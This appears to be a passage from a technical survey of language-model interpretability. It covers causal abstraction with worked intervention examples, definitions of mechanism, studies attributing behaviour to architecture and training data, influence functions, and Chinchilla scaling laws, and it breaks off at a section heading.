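In 2021, researchers from the group who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues gave the term its first explicit definition that year, comparing the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. But language researchers had already been studying the insides of language models for about five years, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods continued this work. The differences were cultural. Many newcomers came from outside language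 research, or from outside machine learning, because they thought understanding language models could reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and a few opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Language researchers often did not know about this work, and some who did complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

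By this time it was hard to tell the two communities apart by method. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newcomers, classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique replaces an activation with one from another run. Nanda credited it to a paper by Meng and colleagues but classed the paper itself, which used the technique to edit a model, as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, before Meng's paper.

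The mechanistic community attracted students and grant money, and many language researchers began to use its label for their own work. Meanwhile, the newcomers took up gradient-based attribution methods, which include saliency maps, so the label came to cover work it was coined to exclude.

By 2026 the social distinction mattered less. Barez, Saphra and colleagues describe the once-scattered communities as increasingly converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They also trace its history to studies decades older than the term, such as Elman's 1991 analysis of a recurrent network's hidden states. The disagreement is now about what the research should achieve. "Pragmatic" researchers want methods that help with safety now, even without a full understanding of the model, while "ambitious" researchers want a complete causal account of its computation, the aim Elhage and colleagues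 once used to define the whole field.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description is true of a complicated network. In Geiger and colleagues' version, a causal model is a set of variables together with a mechanism for each. The mechanism of a variable is the function that determines its value from the values of the others. The network is one such model, the low-level model *L*. The algorithm that a researcher thinks it follows is another, the high-level model *H*. To compare them, the researcher assigns each variable in *H* to a group of variables in *L* and writes a rule, τ, for translating low-level values into high-level ones. Then *H* is an abstraction of *L* if

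τ(*L* after intervention *i*) = *H* after the matching intervention

for every intervention *i* that has a match in *H*. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the simple model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two positive numbers and outputs the larger. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

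*y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*z* = ½(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

For 7 and 3, the three middle values are 4, 0 and 10, and half their total is 7.

One simplified account of a network that outputs the larger of two numbers is a two-step algorithm, "selection", which decides which number is larger and then outputs it. Another algorithm, "gap", adds the absolute difference between the numbers to their sum and halves the result. Both give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so comparing their answers can't show which one the network follows. In Marr's terms, they are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

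An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. The researcher runs the network on one pair of numbers, the source, and records *y*₁ and *y*₂. They then run it on another pair, the base, but replace *y*₁ and *y*₂ with the recorded values. Together, *y*₁ and *y*₂ correspond to each algorithm's intermediate step, which is the decision in selection and the difference in gap. The table shows what happens when the base is 7 and 3.

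| Source of *y*₁ and *y*₂ | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | Network's output | Selection predicts | Gap predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 (no change) | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 and 9 | 0 | 7 | 8.5 | 3 | 8.5 |

In both new sources the second number is larger, so selection predicts that the network will output the second number of the base, 3. No replacement values could make it do so, because *y*₁ and *y*₂ are never negative and the output therefore can't fall below half of 7 + 3, or 5. The network uses only the size of the difference, as in gap, and never uses which number is larger. Geiger and colleagues present selection as an abstraction of this network, but that is true only if changes are limited to the inputs.

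Researchers can score a proposed algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the two interventions above, selection scores 0% and gap scores 100%. Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so the score allows for partial matches.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used the same method on language networks, including a version of BERT, trained to judge how the meanings of two sentences were related. Its success rates count only pairs of examples for which the intervention should change the answer, because an algorithm could otherwise score well on interventions that have no effect. The study also required a search for the right place to intervene, since in principle any location in the network could correspond to a given step of the algorithm.

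For the cabinet sentence, a researcher might propose that the model stores the subject's grammatical number and uses it to choose the verb. They could test this by copying the activations thought to hold the number from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the proposal is right, the model should now give "is" a higher probability than "are".

### What stricter definitions add

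Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to use interventions to support causal claims. Benchmarks and saliency maps do not meet this standard, nor does training data attribution, which traces a behaviour to particular training examples without examining the network's internal computations. An ordinary probe also falls short, because finding that the activations encode whether "keys" is singular or plural does not show that the model uses that information. The probe becomes part of a mechanistic study if the researcher then alters the activations it identified and finds that the model's choice of verb changes.

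Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of a model's activations, their representational units or the transformations applied to them that together produce a behaviour. A circuit is a description of a mechanism, so a published circuit can be incomplete or wrong. They also warn that changing a behaviour by intervening is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism. In the small network, for example, setting *y*₃ to zero changes the output, so *y*₃ matters, but this doesn't establish whether the network follows selection or gap.

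The survey applies its two criteria inconsistently. Its formal definition of mechanistic interpretability requires only that internal computations be examined, not that they be intervened on, and elsewhere it describes probes as one of the field's most widely used tools. The survey therefore uses the term in both the narrow and broad technical senses that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished in 2024. Saphra also co-wrote the survey, so this inconsistency suggests that the narrow sense is hard to enforce.

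Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be:

- model-level, meaning that it explains the network's own probabilities and not the behaviour of a product with search tools and a sampling procedure around it;
- ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions that help people predict it;
- causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps;
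- falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the third condition by describing explanations that fail it because they don't follow the chain of causes. A statistical explanation shows only that *X* changes the probability of *Y*, or *P*(*Y*|*X*) ≠ *P*(*Y*), as hot weather does with ice cream sales. Other explanations rely on a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) or a general law. The requirement that an explanation have no gaps is demanding. An account that stopped at induction heads would fail it for the same reason it fails the end-to-end definition. The model-level condition is less fundamental. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it reflects how the field happened to develop, and that one can imagine a causal-mechanistic study of whole systems.

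They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. For the small network, selection is only behaviourally faithful.

In an account from the philosophy of science, associated with a 2000 paper by Machamer, Darden and Craver, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this account to interpretability researchers. In the induction example, the entities include the two heads, and the activities are attending and copying. The organisation includes the order of the layers, because the induction head can only use a record made by an earlier layer. This account is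 stricter than one that defines a mechanism as a function from causes to effects, because such a function need not have parts.

A mechanism can contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger process, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree, since they hold that a network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour. But they also accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on what that person knows and how much precision they need.

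The two positions are closer than they first appear, because one can accept several correct descriptions of a network and still reject an incorrect one. The full equations of the small network and the gap algorithm both describe it correctly, at different levels of detail, and a researcher can choose whichever is more useful. Selection is an incorrect description of it at any level.

### Can research without interventions explain a mechanism?

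Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense of "mechanism" excludes behavioural testing and descriptions of internal states that make no causal claim. Michaelov and colleagues can include both, because they count behavioural work and list probing without requiring an intervention. If "mechanism" has the narrow sense in their goal clause, and a study must find a mechanism to count, their definition excludes some of its own examples.

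Defining a mechanism as any function from causes to effects is too broad to separate interpretability from evaluation. By that definition, a researcher who changes a word in a prompt and records a different reply has found a mechanism, and most careful evaluations do something like this.

A better reading emphasises the word "goal". A study can help people understand a mechanism without identifying all of it, and Williams and colleagues argue that behaviour is an important source of evidence about what happens inside a model. They recommend looking at edge cases and patterns of failure, where different algorithms may behave differently. For instance, selection and gap give the same answers in ideal arithmetic, but many computers store numbers in a 16-bit format with a maximum of 65,504. Given 40,000 and 30,000, a program that used gap would fail when adding them, while one that used selection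 would output 40,000.

The same approach works for the cabinet sentence. If a model matches the verb to the first noun, it should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "Near the cabinet, the keys". If it reliably gives "are" the higher probability in sentences like this, the first-noun explanation is wrong, and a researcher can show this without access to the weights. But the test cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that would favor the same verb in every sentence tried. To do that, the researcher has to look inside the model and intervene.

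A probe without an intervention has a similar role. If it can read whether "keys" is singular or plural from the activations at "cabinet", then the information has reached that position, which rules out any explanation in which it hasn't. The model may not use the information there, but the researcher now knows where to intervene to find out.

On this reading, a study counts as interpretability if its results favour some explanations of a behaviour over others. A well-designed set of behavioural tests would often qualify, though an overall accuracy score rarely would. Stricter definitions require more, so readers cannot assume that a paper on "interpretability" has established a mechanism in the narrow technical sense.

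## Attributing behaviour to architecture and training data

Anyone who says that a design feature caused a behaviour is making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Had the feature been different and everything else the same, the model would have behaved differently. Write *B*(*d*, *o*, *s*) for the test score of a model with design feature *d*, other design choices *o* and random seed *s*. The effect of changing the feature from *d*₀ to *d*₁ is then

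average of *B*(*d*₁, *o*, *s*) − average of *B*(*d*₀, *o*, *s*),

with both averages taken over seeds. For the cabinet sentence, *B* could be the gap between the logits for "are" and "is", and *d* the share of books in the training text. The formula leaves out whatever happens inside the network between "keys" and "are". It does include *o*, because a feature that matters in a small model may not matter in a large one.

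Researchers can measure how architecture or training data affects behaviour by training new models, look for signs of such an effect in existing models, or estimate how much particular training examples influenced one model.

### Training models that differ in one choice

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested ways of cleaning web text for pretraining. They used 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each cleaning step they tested, they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on text processed with and without it, keeping the architecture and the number of training tokens the same. They trained more than 70 models, which took about 80,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

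One of their filters selected educational pages. A language model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the researchers trained a classifier on most of these ratings. They ran the classifier over the whole 15-trillion-token dataset and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens. Training on these pages instead of the full dataset raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

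This is good evidence that the filter caused the gains, but it doesn't show why. The classifier favoured pages on education and history and cut pages on business, entertainment and travel. The models may have gained from clearer writing or from a different mix of topics.

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. They expected scores to rise, but the scores hardly changed. To find out why, they trained one model on the text the procedure had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text it had deleted, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The deleted text produced the better model, and samples of the kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. This helped explain the scores, because the procedure had been discarding better text than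 it kept. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately gave better results.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, varied the mixture of training text instead of the filter. They trained 460-million-parameter models, some with different shares of computer code and others with different shares of web text. They expected about 8% code to be best for language tasks alone and 15–25% for language and programming together, and the results largely matched. As they also expected, accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell as the share of web text rose. But a second measure, based on loss, was slightly better at 50% web text than at 30%. Each model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned training run, so the results concern small models early in training.

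### Adding a gate to attention

It is harder to keep everything else the same when testing an architecture, because a new component usually adds parameters, and larger models tend to do better anyway. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, faced this problem when they added a gate to attention heads:

*Y*′ = *Y* ⊙ σ(*XW*).

Here *Y* is what a head has gathered from the positions it attends to, *X* is the normalised running sum at the current position, and *W* is a table of learned weights. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate can reduce a head's contribution at one token and leave it almost unchanged at another.

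The main experiment used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token. The gate lowered their perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 6 is about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. The gate added 201 million parameters. To test how much of the improvement came from size, Qiu and colleagues trained another model that put the same number of parameters into extra attention heads. Its perplexity was 5.953, a reduction of about 0.07, compared with 0.27 for the gate. A much smaller gate, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 5.792.

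The size of the effect also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. In one set of 48-layer models, the gate lowered perplexity by 0.13 at one learning rate and by 1.87 at double that rate, where the model without a gate trained badly. Each figure measures the gate's effect only under a particular set of other choices.

Qiu and colleagues tried more than 30 variants, and some help explain why the gate works. An attention head multiplies by two tables of weights in a row with no non-linear function between them, so the two multiplications can do no more than one. The researchers proposed that a gate between the tables lets the head compute things it otherwise could not. If so, a gate after both tables should do little. That gate gave a perplexity of 6.017, almost the same as no gate, while gates at two places between the tables gave 5.761 and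 5.820. They also proposed that the gate helps by setting many contributions close to zero. Looking inside the models, they found that the gate had cut the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

The main comparison reports one number per variant and no variation across seeds, so small differences could be due to chance. The gate's advantage over no gate is better supported because it also appeared in models of different depths and with different amounts of training.

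### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers often train models on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding only correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives a model new reasoning ability or makes it use existing ability more reliably. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning. Each pair shares an architecture and a pretraining run, so the comparison isolates the effect of the further training.

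A score based on one attempt per problem can't separate the two possibilities. Yue and colleagues therefore used pass@*k*, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

A hypothetical base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 80% and lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model averages about 96%, because at least one attempt almost always solves A and usually solves B. The trained model averages 50%, because it never solves B.

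Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made correct solutions more likely without creating new ones, and had made some solutions harder to find. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend what it could solve.

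With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain their similar results in programming, because a solution had to pass a set of tests.

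What counts as ability is more open to disagreement, even among people who accept the same measurements. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given enough attempts, a program choosing tokens at random would solve any problem. They reply, correctly, that making 128 or 1,024 attempts is practical, but a user who wants one correct answer could reasonably say that the trained model is more capable.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite conclusion in its title, for training on problems in a planned order (a curriculum). The two positions are compatible because Yue and colleagues drew their conclusion about the methods in use in early 2025 and called for better ones that might add new abilities. A curriculum that added new abilities would show that the limit lay in those earlier methods rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

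### Why researchers need several seeds

A researcher who trains only one model of each kind may mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the design. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the researcher trains *n* models of each kind. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

σ√(2/*n*).

If σ is 2 percentage points and there is one model of each kind (*n* = 1), the standard error is 2.8 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. With eight models of each kind, the standard error falls to 1 point. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data, using different seeds and different random samples of the text, and averaged the scores. They also chose benchmarks on which repeated runs gave similar results.

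The average score across training runs can be misleading. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI has to study how training produces behaviour. They cite evidence that when models are barely able to learn something, different random seeds produce distinct groups of models with different internal mechanisms. If half the runs learned to match the verb to its subject and the other half learned to match it to the nearest noun, the average score would describe neither group.

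In the cabinet example, a researcher could train several models on ordinary text and several on text with more attractors, then compare their preference for "are". Biderman and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Qin and colleagues (2024), who varied the syntactic complexity of the training text. The text determined whether models learned rules based on sentence structure or shortcuts based on surface features. This suggests that models learn to handle "The keys to the cabinet" partly because their training text contains enough sentences in which a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun, gives bad predictions.

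### Comparing models that already exist

Training dozens of models is expensive, but researchers can study the thousands that already exist. Before doing their own small training runs, Liu and colleagues collected information on 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded features of each model's architecture, such as the number of layers and the type of normalisation, and of its training data, such as the number of tokens and the shares of web text, code and books. They then fitted a regression based on decision trees to predict each model's score on 12 benchmarks from these features.

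The regression was tested by predicting the scores of models left out when fitting it. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four benchmarks. The second column shows the error from guessing the median score, and the last shows how much the extra features reduced the error left after accounting for size and tokens.

| Benchmark | Median score only | Size and tokens | All selected features | Reduction from extra features |
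|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, five examples in the prompt) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |

The extra features helped on every benchmark, but by only about 3% on MathQA, another mathematics test. Most of the reduction in error came from size and token count. On MMLU, these two cut the error by 8.3 points, and the extra features cut it by a further 0.4.

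Liu and colleagues then used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its input features, to find which features most affected the regression's predictions. The share of code in the training data stood out, and models with more than about 20–25% code tended to do better at programming and worse on several language tasks. Architectural choices unrelated to size mattered less. Developers are more likely to release a model with an unusual architecture if it performs well, so the researchers corrected for one form of this bias. After this correction, three now-common architectural choices were associated with gains of only about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

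A SHAP value describes how the regression makes its predictions, and the regression may rely on a feature that has no effect on language models. This can happen because developers make many choices together. Suppose that architecture X adds *a* points to a score and careful filtering adds *b*. If a proportion *p*₁ of the models with X also have filtered data, compared with *p*₀ of the others, the average difference between models with and without X is

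*a* + *b*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose X has no effect, so that *a* is 0, and filtering the data adds 6 points. If 80% of the models with X use filtering and 20% of the others do, X will appear to add 3.6 points. Statisticians call this confounding. Including filtering in the regression solves the problem only if someone has recorded which models use it and enough models have one feature without the other. If every developer who adopts X also filters the data, no regression can separate the two effects.

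Records of training data are often missing. Liu and colleagues partly made up for this by having each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and classifying the results. Where the true mixture was known, the share of web-like text generated correlated strongly with the share in the data (0.92). But generated text is also model behaviour, which limits what it can show about the effects of training data. For example, models that generated more question words did better on ARC. The researchers suggest that this reflects training on questions and answers, but the regression shows only that the two behaviours go together.

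Liu and colleagues say that their analysis is observational and that causal claims need experiments, so they followed it with the 460-million-parameter runs. Someone studying agreement could likewise score the 92 models on sentences with attractors and look for features that predict the scores. If models trained on more books did better, that would be a reason to vary the share of books in a controlled experiment.

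### Tracing a behaviour to single training examples

Neither method says which sentences taught a particular model to prefer "are". Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate this without retraining. The idea is to give one training example slightly more weight and calculate how the finished model would change. Barez and colleagues derive the formula

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*M*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

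where *z* is the training example, *t* is the test input and *M* is the quantity to be explained, such as the logit gap between "are" and "is". Reading from right to left:

- ∇*L*(*z*) shows how fast the loss on the training example rises as each weight in the network increases. Training moves the weights the other way, hence the minus sign.
- *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table that records how sharply the total training loss curves around the final weights. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the weights in place and one example can barely move them. Where it is nearly flat, one example can move them a long way.
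- ∇*M*(*t*) shows how fast the quantity to be explained changes as each weight increases. The ᵀ indicates that the lists are multiplied and summed to give a single number.

A positive result means that giving the example more weight would raise *M*. For a very small case, take a model with one weight, θ, which is itself the logit gap. The model gives "are" the probability 1/(1 + *e*^−θ) and "is" the rest. It learns from 40 sentences, of which 30 continue with "are" and 10 with "is". Training ends when the probability of "are" is 0.75, which makes θ equal to ln 3, or about 1.10. At that point the loss on an "is" sentence has a slope of 0.75, the loss on an "are" sentence has a slope of −0.25, and the curvature is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Since *M* is θ, its own slope is 1. The influences are

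"is" sentence: −1 × (1/0.1875) × 0.75 = −4

"are" sentence: −1 × (1/0.1875) × (−0.25) ≈ +1.33.

Each "is" sentence has three times the influence of an "are" sentence because the model predicted it less well. Adding a second copy of an "is" sentence increases its weight by 1/40, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 4/40, or 0.100. Retraining on all 41 sentences would lower θ by 0.095. The formula can fail completely for larger changes. It predicts that removing all ten "is" sentences would raise θ by 1, but with only "are" sentences left, training would increase θ without limit.

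The formula is harder to apply to real language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely has, and that the Hessian has an inverse, which it often lacks. According to Barez and colleagues, the original version performs poorly in practice. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would also have 10¹⁸ entries. Newer versions use an approximation that always has an inverse, and treat each layer separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, one such method stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.

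The repaired formula estimates how the model would change if the example counted for more while the weights and predictions stayed close to their present values. This may not match the result of training again from the start. Biderman and colleagues warn of a related confusion between methods that estimate what would happen if developers shuffled the data and retrained, and methods that estimate how each example affected one particular run. Examples that come late in training have more influence on the final model, so a sentence could matter a great deal in one run and very little on average.

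Recent work has tried to reduce these problems. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Mlodozeniec and colleagues that estimates how the data affects the distribution of outputs, to account for randomness in training. In 2026 Kowal and colleagues introduced Concept Influence, which traces concepts represented inside the model back to the data, rather than tracing particular outputs. But errors still build up over long training runs, estimates vary between runs, and the largest models take a great deal of computation to analyse.

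OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches the training data for text that matches a model's output. Starting at each word in the output, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. It adjusts the ends to avoid splitting words, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. To search trillions of tokens quickly, it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. It can then find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries.

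A match shows that the model could have memorised the words, but OLMoTrace does not measure whether they affected the output. It is also little help when a model combines material from many places, as in translation or reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model translating an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. An influence function picked out a text about a pop star in which English sentences alternated with Chinese translations. A search for matching words would have missed this text because it was unrelated to dogs or frisbees.

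For the cabinet sentence, OLMoTrace could show whether "the keys to the cabinet are" appears in the training data. It may well appear, since linguists often use the example. If it does not, the model cannot have memorised the whole phrase. An influence function could instead rank the training sentences by how much they widened the gap between "are" and "is". If sentences such as "the letters from the lawyer are" ranked near the top, that would suggest the model had learned something from their structure. If only sentences about keys did, memorised word pairs would be the better explanation.

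### Is this interpretability?

One objection is that most of this work is engineering. Benchmark results are enough for anyone who only wants to know which filter scores higher. Biderman and colleagues would accept part of this criticism, because they argue against methods that produce or predict a property without any account of why they work. But the same paper can contain both engineering and explanation. For example, researchers can compare models with and without a gate to learn whether to add one, then move the gate to different positions to test their explanation of why it helps. That explanation predicts that only some positions will work.

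Barez and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that training data attribution fails both of their tests for mechanistic work, examining a model's internals and intervening on them. They write that these methods attribute a behaviour "entirely to the training data, completely ignoring internal computations". They also leave filtering and rebalancing of training data out of their survey because they consider these safety measures, not tools for understanding existing models. They still devote a section to attribution because researchers increasingly use it to check ideas that come from studying a model's internals.

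They are right about the first test, because a list of influential sentences, however accurate, doesn't show how information about "keys" reaches the verb. The second test is less clear-cut. A controlled training run is an intervention and supports a causal claim, and an influence function estimates the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. Both concern changes to the training, whereas circuit research changes the finished network.

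Much interpretability research is about why a model gave a certain output for a certain input. Biderman and colleagues, who include Barez, argue that it is more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour in training, because an account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces. A circuit found in one checkpoint may be missing from a model trained with another seed. Barez and colleagues do not call data attribution "mechanistic" in their survey, but they include this programme among six orientations in interpretability research, so they still treat the causes of behaviour in training as part of the field.

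There is also evidence that studying only the finished network can miss part of the explanation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a period in training when models did worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. The models had already learned to copy the repeated name, which led to wrong answers, but the components that later suppressed this copying were still weak. Giving an early model the suppression parameters from a later one moved its behaviour part of the way towards that of the later model. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would find the suppression but could easily miss that copying had once caused the models' mistakes.

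## Scaling laws: prediction and explanation

A comparison between two training runs shows the effect of one change in design. In scaling research, people vary two design features, the number of parameters and the amount of training text, over many runs, and fit a formula that relates both to the loss. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

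*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Each term stands for a source of loss:

- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "The keys to the cabinet", a writer might continue with "are", "were" or "in".
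- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, even with perfect training.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The exponents α and β set how quickly the last two terms shrink as the model and the training text grow.

### A worked prediction

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants as follows:

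*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is 482.01/1,350, or 0.357, and the data term is 2085.43/5,863, or 0.356. Adding *E* to these terms gives a loss of 2.530, which is a perplexity of 12.6. The table shows what happens when either quantity grows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
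|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | 0 | 0.356 | 2.173 |

Multiplying either quantity by ten lowers the loss by about 0.2, and multiplying both by ten lowers it by 0.4, which gives a perplexity of 8.4. With only 20 billion tokens, no model, however large, could reach a loss below 2.173.

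### Larger models or more text?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had already found that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and computation increase. When neither data nor computation was the bottleneck, the loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied it by 0.95. This exponent looks much smaller than the later 0.35 because the 2020 formula has no constant term *E*, so its exponent applies to the whole loss rather than only the part that more parameters can remove.

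Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation *C* must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to *C*^0.73. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should use about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, which is about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation.

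Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there, so they underestimated how well models perform when trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, most with more than 500 million parameters.

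In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of the gap to other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had studied small models and left out embeddings when counting parameters. One of those models, with two layers of width 128, had about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table, by the formulas in the 2020 paper. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study under the 2020 conditions, they got exponents close to the 2020 ones.

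*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the earlier set-up and corrected it step by step. Counting the computation in the last layer brought the exponent for model size to 0.699. Correcting the warmup, the initial period of training when the learning rate rises, brought it to 0.603, and tuning the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) to 0.518. The last figure came from runs without learning-rate decay, so the decay schedule matters less than Hoffmann and colleagues had thought.

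### The 2024 refit

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best allocation in three ways. The formula's constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20. To investigate the discrepancy, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again.

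Their refit also implied about 20 tokens per parameter. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller values made the search for the best constants stop before it converged. One sign of a faulty fit was a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original authors confirmed the early stopping.

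The search involves judgement even when it runs properly. It starts from a grid of initial values (4,500 combinations in the original method) and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the range and spacing of this grid are entirely heuristic. The advice on allocation has held up better than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla to test their conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered their original analysis in several ways and found the advice robust.

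The faulty constants can still predict well. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the unrounded originals and the refit both give a loss of 2.530. But in the originals, *E* accounts for 1.693 of that loss and the data term for 0.477, compared with 1.817 and 0.356 in the refit. For 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the predictions differ, with 1.795 from the originals and 1.878 from the refit. A correct prediction near the data therefore doesn't show that the formula correctly separates the sources of the loss.

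### How far the predictions hold

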